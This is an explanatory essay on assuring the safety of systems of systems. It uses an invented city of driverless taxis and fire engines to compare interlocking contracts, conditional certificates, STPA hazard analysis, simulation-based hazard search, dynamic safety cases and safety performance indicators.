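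The evidence supports this modest conclusion. But the same researchers wrote both halves of the cases in the first study, so it can't show how well the method works when the other half comes from a company under pressure to get its drone flying. Neither study shows that interlocking cases reduce collisions. The researchers' motto also changed between the two papers, from "trust but verify" to "trust but monitor", which more accurately describes what the operator does.

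### Generating a case for each flight

Even a partial safety case is too much work for a hobbyist who wants to take a few photographs. *A Family-Based Approach to Safety Cases for Controlled Airspaces* (Hunter, Gohar and colleagues, 2025) proposes having software produce one whenever a pilot asks to enter the airspace. Robyn Lutz and Jane Cleland-Huang of the interlocking-cases team also worked on this project.

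The method starts with a model of everything that can vary between flights, such as the pilot, the aircraft, the mission and the weather. The model is still partial, with 51 features that combine in 288,202 valid ways. The next step is to write one general safety case with blanks in it. When a request arrives, the software fills the blanks from weather services, manufacturers' specifications and the pilot's answers, and checks whether each piece of evidence meets its requirement.

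The worked examples cover five hazards: too much rain or snow, poor visibility, extreme temperatures, strong gusts and too little battery for the trip. Any of them could bring a drone down or send it into other air traffic. If the pilot holds the US certificate for commercial drone flying and has enough experience, the first part of the case is satisfied and the software can stop there. For less experienced pilots, the software checks the weather and the battery. Hunter and colleagues show the results for two drones on sale to the public, both flown within the pilot's sight.

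| | DJI Mini 4 Pro | DEERC D20 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Just over $1,000 | About $50 |
| Planned flight | 16 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Flight time on a full battery | 34 minutes | About 10 minutes |
| Wind gusts | 6 m/s | 8 m/s |
| Maximum wind speed | 10 m/s | 3 m/s (assumed) |
| Result | Passes | Fails on wind |

The D20's manual tells owners not to fly in wind but gives no maximum wind speed, so the researchers chose a cautious default of 3 m/s. They acknowledge that other values, including zero, might be justified. Defaults like this are sensible when a partner leaves something out, because the missing information counts against the request. The method is weaker for home-built drones, whose pilot may be the only source of information.

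A certified, experienced pilot who wanted to fly the D20 in the same gusts would pass, because the software would stop at the first part of the case. Hunter and colleagues accept this because regulators generally trust certified pilots to do their own checks. They also leave open what should happen when a case fails. Under closed access, the airspace manager refuses the flight. Under open access, the manager checks only whether the pilot is certified or trusted, and the safety case becomes a checklist. American rules currently lean towards open access, so a trusted pilot could read in the safety case that the wind was too strong and still take off.

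Neither worked example tests a drone against other drones. The feature model distinguishes sparse from congested airspace, but the examples cover only the pilot, the weather and the battery. The 2025 work therefore demonstrates contracts between systems more narrowly than the earlier study, though it does more to reduce the effort of producing them.

### Certificates that machines check for themselves

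Sometimes engineers can't know beforehand which systems will be connected. A farmer may connect one company's baler to another company's tractor, and the baler can then take over the tractor's speed and steering. There are too many possible combinations to certify each one in advance.

Schneider and Trapp developed conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, for such cases. *WAP: Digital Dependability Identities* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021) describes how they work. As with an ordinary certificate, safety experts or an independent body examine the safety argument for one machine before it goes on sale. But the certificate they issue is a set of conditional guarantees, each tied to demands that nobody can check until the machine has a partner. The certificate is machine-readable, so the machines can check those demands themselves.

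For example, a baler's certificate might contain two variants (the figures here are invented). The baler will work safely at up to 10 km/h if the tractor guarantees that its speed reading is accurate to within 1 km/h, and at up to 5 km/h if the tractor guarantees accuracy to within only 3 km/h. When the farmer connects a tractor that guarantees only the looser accuracy, the baler selects the slower variant. If the tractor can guarantee neither, the baler does not take control.

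A condition can also refer to runtime evidence, meaning any yes-or-no check made during operation, such as whether the temperature is within limits. Schneider and colleagues include it because some conditions must cover the combination of machines or its surroundings. *Overture*, an introduction to ConSerts from Fraunhofer IESE, the German research institute where Schneider and Trapp worked, describes a check with two stages. When systems are grouped, software compares their certificates to see whether they could operate safely in principle. If they could, monitors collect the runtime evidence and the partners' current guarantees. A system whose demands are met can offer guarantees to others, so the checks can run along a chain.

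Schneider and colleagues also want manufacturers to put their safety information in a central registry, with trade secrets removed, so that a newcomer can check compatibility before launch. This partly addresses the worry that companies won't share their safety cases, because a partner needs to see the guarantee and who certified it, but not necessarily the design drawings.

People approve each conditional guarantee in advance, and the machines only check which ones apply in the field. This makes the certificates easier to trust, but someone must have foreseen the kind of partnership involved. Tractors and balers share a communication standard and a limited set of ways to work together, but nobody has written a comparable list for a driverless taxi and everything it might meet.

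### Forty-five contracts or ten

If every system needs a contract with every other, n systems need n(n − 1)/2 contracts. If each needs a contract only with one shared infrastructure case, as in the drone scheme, they need n contracts.

| Systems | Contracts between every pair | Contracts with one shared case |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 100 |

The difference matters most when a system is added or a guarantee changes. An eleventh system would need ten new contracts in the first arrangement and one in the second. A company that alters its guarantee would have to revisit its contract with every partner in the first arrangement, but in the second it would only have to show that it still meets the shared rules.

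But the shared case is harder to write than any of the contracts it replaces, because its writers have to show that any mixture of drones that obey the rules will be safe together, including mixtures nobody has flown. Kelly describes a similar idea for aircraft in which several functions share one computer. Engineers make a "backplane" argument that the computer keeps each function's memory separate and that any interference through shared connections is predictable and manageable. They then have less to prove about the other functions when they write the case for each one. Guidance for such aircraft still lists confirming the combined behaviour as a separate task.

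An error in a shared case also affects every system that relies on it. If the airspace operator sets the minimum distance between drones too low, all ten drones can meet their contracts and still be too close together. If each pair had its own contract, a mistake in one might affect only that pair.

Someone must also have the authority to run the shared case. An airspace operator can refuse entry to a drone without a safety case. Road traffic is close to the end of Maier's scale with the least central control, and a fire service can't bar a taxi company from the streets for declining to sign a contract. The MISRA consortium doubted that road organisations would think formal contracts worth the effort, and that doubt applies here too, unless a regulator requires them.

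### People who sign nothing

Pedestrians and cyclists do not have safety cases or publish guarantees. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes assumptions that no other component can satisfy. A factory robot that detects workers with an infrared camera depends on their body heat showing through their clothes. The factory's owner can restrict what workers wear, but a taxi company cannot control whether people crossing a road wear thick coats.

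Supporters of contracts can include these people in E, the shared environment, and make the assumptions about them weak enough to be almost certainly true. For example, a developer might assume a maximum running speed for pedestrians but not that they look before crossing. The system then has to be safe around careless people too, which will probably make it slower. Less cautious assumptions rely on measurements of how people behave, and these can go out of date if people change how they act around the machines.

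### Partners who misreport

A contract gives little protection if the guarantee is false. The *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II Safety Recommendation Document*, from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, describes a demonstration flight at Goodwood Aerodrome in July 2019. The pilot lost control of a 95 kg unmanned aircraft and operated its kill switch, which had no effect. The aircraft climbed to about 8,000 feet, entered controlled airspace where flights wait to land at Gatwick, and fell into a field about 40 metres from occupied houses when its battery ran out. Nobody was hurt.

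The operator had a safety case for its flights, but the investigators found that the aircraft was poorly built and that its makers had not designed, built or tested it to any recognisable standard. The switch for ending the flight didn't work, so anyone relying on a guarantee that the pilot could always end the flight would have been misled.

Monitoring is the drone researchers' main protection against false claims, and it would have shown this aircraft leaving its permitted area, but by then nobody could have stopped it. A monitor can't reveal that a kill switch is broken until somebody uses it, so an airspace operator would do better to require the pilot to demonstrate the switch on the ground before entry. Schneider and colleagues rely on independent examination before sale, which could also catch a fault like this if the examiners inspected the aircraft as well as the paperwork.

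*Digital Twins for Trust Building in Autonomous Drones through Dynamic Safety Evaluation* (2023) instead proposes that a drone send its partner a digital twin, a virtual model that includes its planned behaviour and the properties that matter for safety. The partner could compare the plan with what the drone then does. It would soon notice if the drone left its planned route, but it would learn nothing about safety equipment that the drone has not yet needed.

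### Assumptions nobody wrote down

A contract check compares only what the two sides have written. If the fire service has never listed its expectation that drivers will pull over for a siren, the taxi company's guarantees can meet every listed need without covering that one. The fire service may have left it out because drivers have always pulled over, and the people who depend on this most may be the least likely to think of it.

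Adler and Klaes describe the same difficulty inside a single machine. A robot that swerves around people has to predict their speed and direction and allow for what its sensors can't detect, and each prediction requires assumptions about the setting. Adler and Klaes want developers to explain how they derived their assumptions and why they believe the list is complete. This is better than a bare list because an auditor can challenge the explanation, but the auditor may share the developers' blind spots.

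Kelly's interface headings help because a team that has to fill in "reliance on objectives addressed elsewhere" must at least ask whether its case has any. A safety case for the shared infrastructure probably helps more, because the airspace operator's engineers analyse the hazards of the whole airspace and then ask every drone developer questions, including some the developer would never have thought to ask. But to find emergent hazards, those engineers have to study how the drones behave together, and a list of guarantees and needs is only a starting point for that.

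## The third view: analyse the whole system of systems

Comparing two contracts can't reveal a danger that neither organisation has written down. Engineers who take the third view therefore start by analysing the taxis, fire engines, streets and control rooms as one system. They ask how people could come to harm in it, then work out what each part must do to prevent that harm.

### Dangers that belong to no single part

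*Engineering Safety-Critical Complex Systems* (Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly, 2008) illustrates the idea with artificial platelets, tiny devices that doctors would inject into a bleeding patient to speed up clotting. A platelet might drift into the wrong tissue, a danger that designers could address by making each platelet recognise this and destroy itself. The platelets might also form a clot large enough to block a blood vessel. A single platelet can't detect this danger, because the size of a clot depends on many platelets.

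The emergent hazard in the invented city is similar. No taxi can detect that 12 of them have stopped on one engine's route, though each can detect that it has stopped. Alexander and colleagues also warn that, for the platelets, there is no simple way to calculate a tolerable failure rate for each part from a tolerable accident rate for the whole.

They define a system-of-systems hazard as a condition of the whole configuration that can lead to an accident. The definition leaves out dangers confined to one machine, such as an aircraft crashing because its engine failed, since existing methods handle those fairly well. Suppose instead that a military reconnaissance aircraft mistakes a civilian car for an enemy tank. What happens to the car depends on the weapons other units have, the procedures they follow, and whether the soldiers are tense or think there is a ceasefire. In some circumstances,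 normal behaviour by everyone involved may be enough to cause an accident.

Nancy Leveson, the safety researcher who doubts the value of safety cases, builds a theory of accidents on this point. In her theory, safety is a property of a system, not of its parts. Whether a stationary taxi is safe depends on what is behind it. Accidents happen when the people and machines in control fail to keep the system within safe limits, and a broken component is only one possible reason for that. Making the parts more reliable won't help if they already do what their designers intended. If the taxi company perfected its stopping system, its taxis would still block the fire engine.

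### Leveson's quarrel with safety cases

Leveson (2016) observes in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that certifiers differ greatly in how they decide whether a product is safe enough and in what evidence they require. Leveson's main objection to safety cases is that the engineers who write them are prone to confirmation bias.

The regulator may then pick up the same bias. In a 2014 exchange on the System Safety Mailing List, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson as suggesting that safety cases lead regulators to think like the people presenting the evidence, when regulators ought to act as adversaries. Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the US regulator's behalf don't suffer badly from the same bias. His example is weaker now, because after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, a congressional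 inquiry criticised how much approval work the regulator had delegated to Boeing. But if delegated approval is biased too, the problem isn't peculiar to safety cases, which was probably Ladkin's point.

Both sides cite the Nimrod inquiry. The MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* cites it as evidence that safety cases contributed to the accident, and describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments and do little to make them true. But Haddon-Cave also concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss, and Hawkins quotes him as saying that safety cases are about "managing risk, not assuming safety". The inquiry seems to be better evidence against bad safety cases than against safety cases in general.

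Advocates such as Habli and colleagues take confirmation bias seriously. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research showing that a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce. Defeaters are a partial remedy, because a writer who has to list reasons for doubt must look for some of the flaws an adversary would look for.

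Leveson's alternative starts from how harm could happen, which ought to reduce bias. But a team that already believes its system is safe could fill in any method's tables complacently. An experiment showing that users of Leveson's method are less biased would strengthen the case for it.

### STPA on the taxis and the fire service

The method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. Leveson and John Thomas set it out in a 2018 handbook, and engineers use it in aviation, rail, defence and the car industry. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) divides it into four stages. Suppose the invented city's council persuades engineers from the taxi company and the fire service to carry out an STPA together.

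They begin with losses, the outcomes that nobody involved will accept. The engineers choose two: someone dies in a fire because the engine came late, and someone is hurt in a collision with a taxi. They then name the hazards, which in STPA are states of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough:

- H1: a fire engine answering a call cannot get along its route.
- H2: a taxi moves when it cannot do so safely.

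The engineers invert each hazard to get a constraint. H1 becomes the rule that an engine answering a call must be able to travel along its route. Neither organisation's safety case contained this rule.

At this stage the engineers also decide what counts as the system. They include both organisations and the streets but leave out the electricity supplier, so a power cut becomes one of the bad conditions the system has to withstand.

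Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who can direct whom. Downward arrows are control actions, and upward arrows are feedback. The taxi's software stops the car. The company's remote staff can tell a stopped taxi to move, and the taxi sends them its position. The fire service's control room sends out an engine, and the crew radios back. The finished diagram has no arrow between the fire service's control room and the taxi company's staff. A contract check could have missed this gap, but it is hard to overlook on the diagram.

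The third stage takes each control action and asks how it could be unsafe. There are four possibilities: the controller doesn't give it, gives it when it causes a hazard, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for the wrong length of time. Here are two of the actions:

| Control action | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software stops the taxi | Taxi drives on although its sensors have failed (H2) | Taxi stops on a route an engine needs (H1) | Taxi stops after entering a junction instead of before (H1) | Taxi stays put after it could safely move (H1) |
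| Staff tell a stopped taxi to move | Taxi stays on the route as an engine approaches (H1) | Taxi moves into the engine's path (H1, H2) | Order arrives after the engine has reached the taxi (H1) | Manoeuvre ends with the taxi half in the lane (H1) |

The first two entries in the top row conflict. If the taxi never stops, it will hit something, but if it always stops when in doubt, it will sometimes block an engine, even when nothing malfunctions. The company's own safety case dealt only with collisions.

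In the last stage, the engineers write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might happen. For example, staff may leave a taxi on the route of an approaching engine because nobody has told them it is coming. They may also have the wrong process model, STPA's term for a controller's understanding of what it controls. If the company has taught them that a stopped taxi is safe, they will probably attend to the passenger first.

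A third scenario is the power cut. Suppose the company has 20 remote staff and each needs two minutes to move a taxi, so together they clear 10 a minute. With 400 taxis stopped, they need 40 minutes. Only 12 of the taxis are on the engine's route, but staff who don't know which ones will clear them in an arbitrary order. On average, the last of 12 randomly placed items in a queue of 400 is at position

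12 × 401/13 ≈ 370,

so the route stays blocked for about 37 minutes. If the staff have the fire service's map, they can move all 12 in the first two minutes. The engineers can now write a specific requirement: the company must be able to sort its stopped taxis by whether they block an engine. They also need a further scenario for a power cut that takes down the mobile network, when the map would be no help.

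STPA doesn't measure how serious these problems are. The engineers would fill in the same table for 200 taxis as for 4,000, although the larger fleet would block the engine 20 times as often. Mylius accepts that the method is qualitative, but argues that expert judgement may be the best available guide where data are scarce and the worst events have no precedent. That is a fair defence for new kinds of AI, but the taxi company has logs, so it should use STPA to find the problem and then calculate how large it is.

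The evidence that STPA finds problems other methods miss is encouraging but thin. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects that had probably contributed to at least four major incidents. But the pilot concerned the reliability of Google's services, not physical safety, and the engineers were judging the incidents in hindsight. Thomas, who co-wrote the account of the pilot, also co-wrote the STPA handbook. Mylius says other systematic methods might produce similar results.

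### Turning the analysis into a safety case

Mylius, who writes about advanced AI systems, shows how to build a safety case from STPA, so engineers can use both despite Leveson's criticism. The top claim is that the system is safe to deploy in a stated context. It is supported by claims that the developers have prevented each loss, which are supported in turn by claims that they have prevented each hazard. The argument then covers the control actions, the ways each could be unsafe and the loss scenarios that could lead to this. It ends with evidence that a specific safeguard deals with each scenario.

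Every safeguard then has a line leading up to the top claim, and engineers can follow it when an assumption turns out to be false. Suppose the city's safety case relies on staff moving taxis out of an engine's way, which assumes that the mobile network survives a power cut, and one evening the network fails during a power cut. The engineers find the safeguard that depends on this assumption and follow the line to the scenario of staff leaving a taxi on the route, then to H1, and finally to the claim that nobody dies because an engine came late. They have to revise that part of the case, but can leave alone the claims about sensors that don't depend on the network.

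This is an advantage over a long document in which the same assumption is hard to find. But it depends on somebody recording the assumption and then noticing that it has failed. In the city, the fire crew would probably notice first, and they would need to know whom to tell.

### Searching a simulation for accidents

Engineers doing an STPA have to imagine each scenario, whereas Alexander and colleagues used a computer to search for scenarios. One of the researchers, Tim Kelly, also developed the method of dividing safety cases into modules. The group studied networked military units and air traffic control, where too many things happen at once for a person to follow.

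Their method uses a multi-agent simulation, in which each aircraft, vehicle or person is a separate program that perceives its surroundings, forms goals and acts on them. Engineers start from an existing description of the system and choose the accidents they care about, such as collisions. They then list deviations, the ways an agent might depart from what its designers expect. To find these, they apply five guide words to each of six parts of a generic agent, which gives 30 prompts. The computer runs the simulation with different combinations of deviations and logs what happens.

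The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Thirty deviations that can each be present or absent give 2³⁰ combinations, which is more than a billion. Alexander and colleagues therefore give every deviation a probability and run only the combinations that are more likely than a cut-off. They take the cut-off from the nuclear industry, where analysts ignore dangerous events that seem less likely than one in ten million per year of operation.

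To see how much this saves, suppose that each deviation has a 1% chance of occurring in a run and that the cut-off is one in ten million per run. Three deviations together have a chance of one in a million, so the computer tries them. Four have a chance of one in 100 million, so it doesn't. The number of combinations with at most three deviations is

1 + 30 + 435 + 4,060 = 4,526.

The runs still produce far more data than anyone can read. A machine-learning program therefore searches the data for rules that connect deviations with accidents, such as "if aircraft 1 loses its radio, it collides with aircraft 2". It uses decision trees because people can read the rules they produce. *System of systems hazard analysis using simulation and machine learning* (Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly, 2006) demonstrated this step on a military system of systems. These rules don't explain how an accident happened,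 so another tool works backwards through the log. It might find that a drone received a report of an enemy's position, formed the goal of destroying the enemy, chose an air strike and dropped a bomb.

The researchers tried the full method on two case studies, one hypothetical and one supplied by industry. They describe the hazards they found as "interesting" and the results as promising, and recommend repeating the work on a real project. They consider the simulation useful if it finds one real hazard that other methods missed, even if it also produces several unrealistic ones. In their view, it becomes impractical only if engineers spend too much time investigating the unrealistic ones.

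In a large fleet, the cut-off can exclude combinations that are each very unlikely but together quite common. In the invented city, each taxi spends one part in 12,000 of its time stopped. If the stops are independent, the chance that two particular taxis are stopped at the same moment is one in 144 million, so a search with the same cut-off would exclude every such pair. But 4,000 taxis make about 8 million pairs, and the chance that at least two taxis are stopped somewhere in the city at any moment is about 4.5%.

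The power cut is worse, because the search would treat it as 400 separate coincidences. An engineer could correct both problems by treating the fleet as a group and adding "power cut" as a single deviation, but would have to think of power cuts first.

Later researchers guided the search in other ways. Alexander worked with Kester Clegg on searching air traffic sectors for risk. *Testing Method for Multi-UAV Conflict Resolution* (Zou, Alexander and McDermid, 2016) tests how drones resolve conflicts with one another, using a search that optimises for several objectives at once. A search guided towards danger can keep improbable cases, but someone must still judge afterwards whether they could happen.

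### Doubt about the analysis itself

Finding hazards is easier than showing that none are left. Alexander and colleagues distinguish two ways a hazard can go unfound: the search may miss it even though it is in the model, or the model may omit it. More computing power helps the search, but no experiment can settle whether the model omits a real hazard, so engineers need a theory of when it is reasonable to believe that they have looked hard enough.

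Safety researchers call this kind of doubt assurance uncertainty. It concerns the safety argument and is separate from the risk the argument describes. In the invented city, the one-in-100 chance that an engine meets a stopped taxi is a risk. The possibility that the 3% behind that figure comes from an old map is assurance uncertainty, and so is the possibility that taxis don't stop independently. The company could halve the risk by halving its fleet, but that would not resolve the doubt about the map.

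The doubt tends to grow with the number of interactions, because each organisation's argument then relies on more facts that other people control. In a 2021 Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) paper, Simon Burton described a framework for assessing the safety of complex systems. Engineering X's *Safer Complex Systems*, a report on the framework, considers controls applied by engineers during design, by managers, and by people during operation. It finds that growing complexity threatens existing management controls and the ability to govern.

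A power cut in the city would test all three. The taxis' designers chose stopping as the safe response, the company's managers hired 20 remote staff, and those staff have to clear the streets. Both decisions could be sensible on an ordinary day. The report's recommendations include using data to predict failures of whole systems and making complex systems more resilient. Resilience seems more important here, because it can help with events that nobody predicted. For example, the company could make every taxi able to pull into a side street on its own when it loses contact.

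A detailed simulation can also hide the doubt. Alexander and colleagues worry that engineers who watch an attractive animation without an accident will take it as evidence that there are no hazards. They also worry that engineers may stop looking for other explanations once the tool that explains accidents has produced a plausible one.

### What IEC 63187 asks for

Defence has gone furthest towards writing this view into a standard, IEC 63187, which the International Electrotechnical Commission was still drafting in 2024. It covers system safety in complex defence programmes. Inge, Gardner and Brooking explain in *Rationalising safety cases for naval systems* why navies want it. A warship's weapons, sensors and engines come from many suppliers. Some of this equipment is older than the ship, and some will be added decades after launch. Outside consultants often write its safety cases with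 little access to its design. It can then be unclear what a piece of equipment was supposed to contribute to the ship's safety, and so what the navy would lose by replacing it.

Inge, a member of the group drafting the standard, and the other two writers call safety an emergent property and reject the argument that a ship is safe because its components are. Under the draft, the team responsible for the ship turns the ship's safety objectives into requirements for each part. If a part creates a hazard that its team can't control, or two parts interact dangerously, the team passes the problem up to the level that can deal with it. The draft also allows for old and off-the-shelf equipment whose designers never saw the ship's objectives.

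*Holistic Assurance Case for System-of-Systems* (Ferrell and Anderegg, 2022) describes a related problem in civil aviation. Engineers commonly control a hazard in one aircraft system through a safeguard in another, but have no formal way to record this. Another company may then modify the second system without knowing that the first depends on it. Ferrell and Anderegg want the aircraft manufacturer to bring the suppliers' safety cases together and state these dependencies explicitly.

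Both proposals depend on someone being in charge of the whole system of systems. A navy can tell a sonar supplier to change its design, and an aircraft manufacturer can choose another supplier. But before the taxi company's engineers could pass the fire engine problem up a level, they would have to find out who, if anyone, is in charge there.

### Where the whole ends

Pelliccione, Knauss and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond connected cars* that one car can belong to several systems of systems at once. A taxi is part of the city's traffic, but it also depends on a mobile network and an electricity grid, and it might carry a patient to hospital. Each of these systems has its own dependencies. An analyst can never follow them all, so they have to draw a boundary somewhere, much as in the first view but further out.

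Pelliccione and colleagues, who worked with Volvo, distinguish designing a car that can take part in a system of systems from designing the whole system of systems. Most of their work is about the car. For the whole system, they call for cooperation between carmakers, road authorities and cities.

Even some of the people who developed these methods had doubts about the concept. Rob Alexander co-wrote two papers for the same conference in August 2011, one on the need for safety cases for systems of systems and the other titled *Is the "System of Systems" a Useful Concept for Hazard Analysis?* (Rae and Alexander, 2011). Rae and Alexander begin the second paper by noting that practicality governs safety analysis more than formal abstractions do, and that no fixed procedure will find every hazard in a system. A practical analyst could start from the losses and include whatever can plausibly cause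 them, as the city's engineers did. This gives the analysis a boundary, although people could reasonably disagree about where it should be.

Wherever the system's edge is drawn, there are too many states inside it to check. If each of 4,000 taxis is either moving or stopped, the fleet has 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible states, a number with more than 1,200 digits, even ignoring the taxis' positions. A search can reach only a tiny fraction of these. Most are probably harmless or nearly identical, so which states the search checks matters more than how many.

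People adapt, which is a harder problem for simulation. *Agent based modelling and mental simulation for resilience engineering in air transport* (Stroeve and Everdij, 2018) recommends agent-based models for studying resilience in systems made up of people and technology. *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* (Ireland, Innes and colleagues, 2023) combines STPA with simulation to help engineers find accidents that could follow from wrong assumptions about a system's surroundings, though the work was still a proof of concept. Both approaches could help engineers explore what would happen if drivers began to cut in front of driverless taxis.

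But the drivers in a simulation can do only what its programmers allow. The programmers can make them cut in, or let them learn to do so by rewarding short journeys, but can't easily include a trick that no driver has tried yet. Experiments that put real AI agents together avoid part of this problem because nobody has to write the agents' behaviour by hand, but a city can't test its motorists this way before the taxis arrive. If the simulated drivers always keep a safe distance, the company will never see one discover that a driverless taxi will always brake, however many times it runs the model.

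## The fourth view: revise the case as the world changes

Real drivers may invent a trick that no programmer put into the simulation, so some assumptions in the taxi company's safety case will probably turn out to be wrong however careful its engineers are. People who hold the fourth view think that no list of assumptions made before deployment will last, so a safety case must include an argument about how its owners will notice and deal with changes.

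The law has long required something similar. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, quote British railway regulations from 1994 that required anyone who had prepared a safety case to revise it "whenever it is appropriate". They add that such rules give engineers little advice on how. In 2015 Denney, Pai and Habli introduced the term "dynamic safety case" for a safety case revised throughout a system's life. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, credit them with the term but find that the early research did not explain how to define the monitors or respond to their results.

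### Safe at deployment and safe in future

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a template for this kind of argument at Adelard, a British safety consultancy, for the UK defence laboratory Dstl. They had in mind an uncrewed vehicle that carries equipment and a surveillance drone, but most of the template would also suit a taxi fleet. The template splits the argument into three claims: first that the safety requirements are the right ones, then that the system meets them at deployment, and finally that it will still meet them in future.

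The argument about the future has three main claims. Suppose the taxi company decides that a taxi which can't continue should pull into a side street. It would have to show that:

- The agreed change is adequate. The people affected have agreed to it, and engineers have assessed what else it alters. Taxis that turn into side streets may cross cycle lanes, for example, so the software that checks their movements may need new rules.
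- The company implements and deploys the change correctly. It repeats earlier tests on the new software and perhaps tries it in a few taxis first. Old and new versions then share the streets, so the company also has to show that they are safe together.
- The change infrastructure is adequate. The company has the people and procedures to spot the need for a change, decide on it and approve it.

Under the third claim, Bloomfield and colleagues separate changes to the system from changes to the ecosystem. They divide changes to the system by how quickly someone must respond.

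| Response | Examples in the template | Invented example for the taxis |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Component failures, attacks, unexpected behaviour by others | Staff move a taxi out of an engine's way |
| Medium term | Further development, security updates | Engineers write the side-street software |
| Longer term | Maintenance, new laws and regulations | The company adjusts to a new rule on stopping |

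The ecosystem has its own branch because it changes more slowly. Roads and communication networks serve many systems, so several organisations have to agree before anyone can alter them. Bloomfield and colleagues expect most of these changes to come from new laws, standards and good practice. The company's problem with the fire service belongs partly in this branch, but a blocked fire engine needs a faster response than the template provides for.

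The procedures for handling change can also go out of date. A company then needs procedures for changing those procedures, and so on without end. Bloomfield and colleagues stop after one step, which seems sensible.

They also list defeaters. One is that changes may come too often for the procedures to capture. To mitigate this, they suggest running the system inside a monitor that continually checks its performance, and deciding beforehand how far each parameter may change. Another is that nobody may be able to certify the updated system. For this, they recommend requirements that a non-technical official can understand, and an assessment of the risk of not updating, since leaving a critical flaw in place may be worse. These measures would help the official decide, but they wouldn't provide evidence that the new version is safe. In one of their diagrams, they leave open a doubt about retesting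 machine-learning components because the evidence may not be strong enough to remove it.

### Open systems dependability

The template builds on the standard IEC 62853, *Open systems dependability* (2018). An open system is one whose boundaries, functions and structure change over time, and which different people describe differently. Nobody fully understands such a system or its risks. Most systems are open to some degree, and engineers use the term when the openness matters to the question they are discussing.

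IEC's term for what happened between the taxis and the fire engine is "interaction error", an error that arises between items even though each performs to its specification.

The standard groups the necessary work under four headings, which it calls process views:

- Consensus building: the people involved agree on what the system is for, how it works and what surrounds it.
- Accountability achievement: they settle in advance what follows if somebody breaks the agreement, including who provides a remedy.
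- Failure response: they prepare to keep the service going as far as possible when something fails.
- Change accommodation: they adapt the system to new conditions and learn from failures, which means renewing the consensus.

In the second view, a contract guarantees nothing once its assumptions fail. IEC wants the parties to be ready to act beyond their explicit agreements, so that people can trust the system "even under broken assumptions". It reasons that the parties cannot prevent a cause they did not anticipate, but they can identify the functions that matter most, work out what losing them would do, and arrange to restore them quickly. The city could protect the fire engine's ability to get through by working out what crews should do if taxis fill the street for any reason, without having to think of power cuts.

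Bloomfield and colleagues tried the failure-response part in their earlier project on road vehicles. They took an imaginary parcel service with driverless vans, turned the standard's outcomes into requirements, and checked the service's specification against them. The exercise added more than 20 specifications but left some requirements open, because nobody could judge public trust in the service, for example, before it was running. The researchers warned that the standard's detailed requirements are very numerous and would be hard to apply in the car industry at that time. The exercise shows that the standard helps engineers find gaps in a design. It gives little evidence about whether separate organisations would reach a consensus, because an imaginary service has no competitors or fire brigade to negotiate with.

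### A safety performance indicator for the taxis

Noticing a change requires measurement. UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators. Each indicator is attached to a claim in the safety case and compares a measurement with a threshold. When the measurement crosses the threshold, engineers treat the claim as false and respond.

Suppose the taxi company has signed the contract that lets it run 4,000 taxis. Its promise that an engine will meet a stopped taxi on no more than one run in 1,000 depends on how often the taxis stop. At one unplanned stop per 2,000 hours, a fleet that runs around the clock makes

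4,000 × 24/2,000 = 48 stops a day.

The company could then define an indicator as follows:

- Assumption: the fleet makes about 48 unplanned stops a day.
- Measurement: the number of unplanned stops each day, taken from the taxis' logs.
- Threshold: 72 stops.
- Action: the company tells the fire service that day, keeps its taxis off the engine's route and looks for the cause.

The daily number of stops varies by chance. If stops are independent of one another and occur at the usual rate, the count reaches 72 about once in four years. If the rate doubles to 96 a day, the count reaches 72 on more than 99% of days. Because the indicator counts stops across the whole fleet, the count also rises if the company adds taxis.

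Keeping taxis off one route is a moderate response. Ratiu and colleagues describe responses ranging from wider safety margins, such as lower speeds, to grounding the fleet. They also want engineers to find out why the indicator crossed its threshold and then update the safety case, the system or both.

### How long it takes to notice a doubling

Few harms happen as often as 48 times a day. Suppose an event happens at random, on average m times in some period. To check whether its frequency has doubled, somebody can count the events in the next period and raise an alarm if the count exceeds a chosen level. Lowering that level catches more real changes but also produces more false alarms.

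If m is 1, the alarm level has to be 4 events to keep the chance of a false alarm below 5%. An alarm at that level would catch a doubling only about one time in seven. If m is 10, an alarm at 16 events gives a false alarm in about 5% of periods and catches a doubling in about 84%. (These figures come from the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events.)

So a reasonable test needs a period long enough for about ten events at the old rate. If an event used to happen with probability p on each run, that takes about 10/p runs. For a fire engine that makes ten runs a day on the route, the waiting times are:

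| What people count | Frequency before the doubling | Time needed to expect ten |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned stops anywhere | 48 a day | 5 hours |
| Unplanned stops on the engine's route | 1.44 a day | 7 days |
| Runs on which a taxi blocks the engine | 1 in 1,000 runs | 2.7 years |
| Deaths, if one blocked run in 50 causes one | 1 in 50,000 runs | 137 years |

If the fire service combined records from 20 engines on similar routes, it would count ten blocked runs in 50 days instead of 2.7 years, but the total might hide a problem on a single route. Repeating a test also adds false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run on every five-hour period, would raise one about every four days, which is why the company's daily threshold is stricter.

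Blocked runs and deaths are lagging indicators, which record failures after they happen, while stops are a leading indicator, which people can use to predict them. UL 4600 does not allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone, and the last row of the table is a good reason for that rule.

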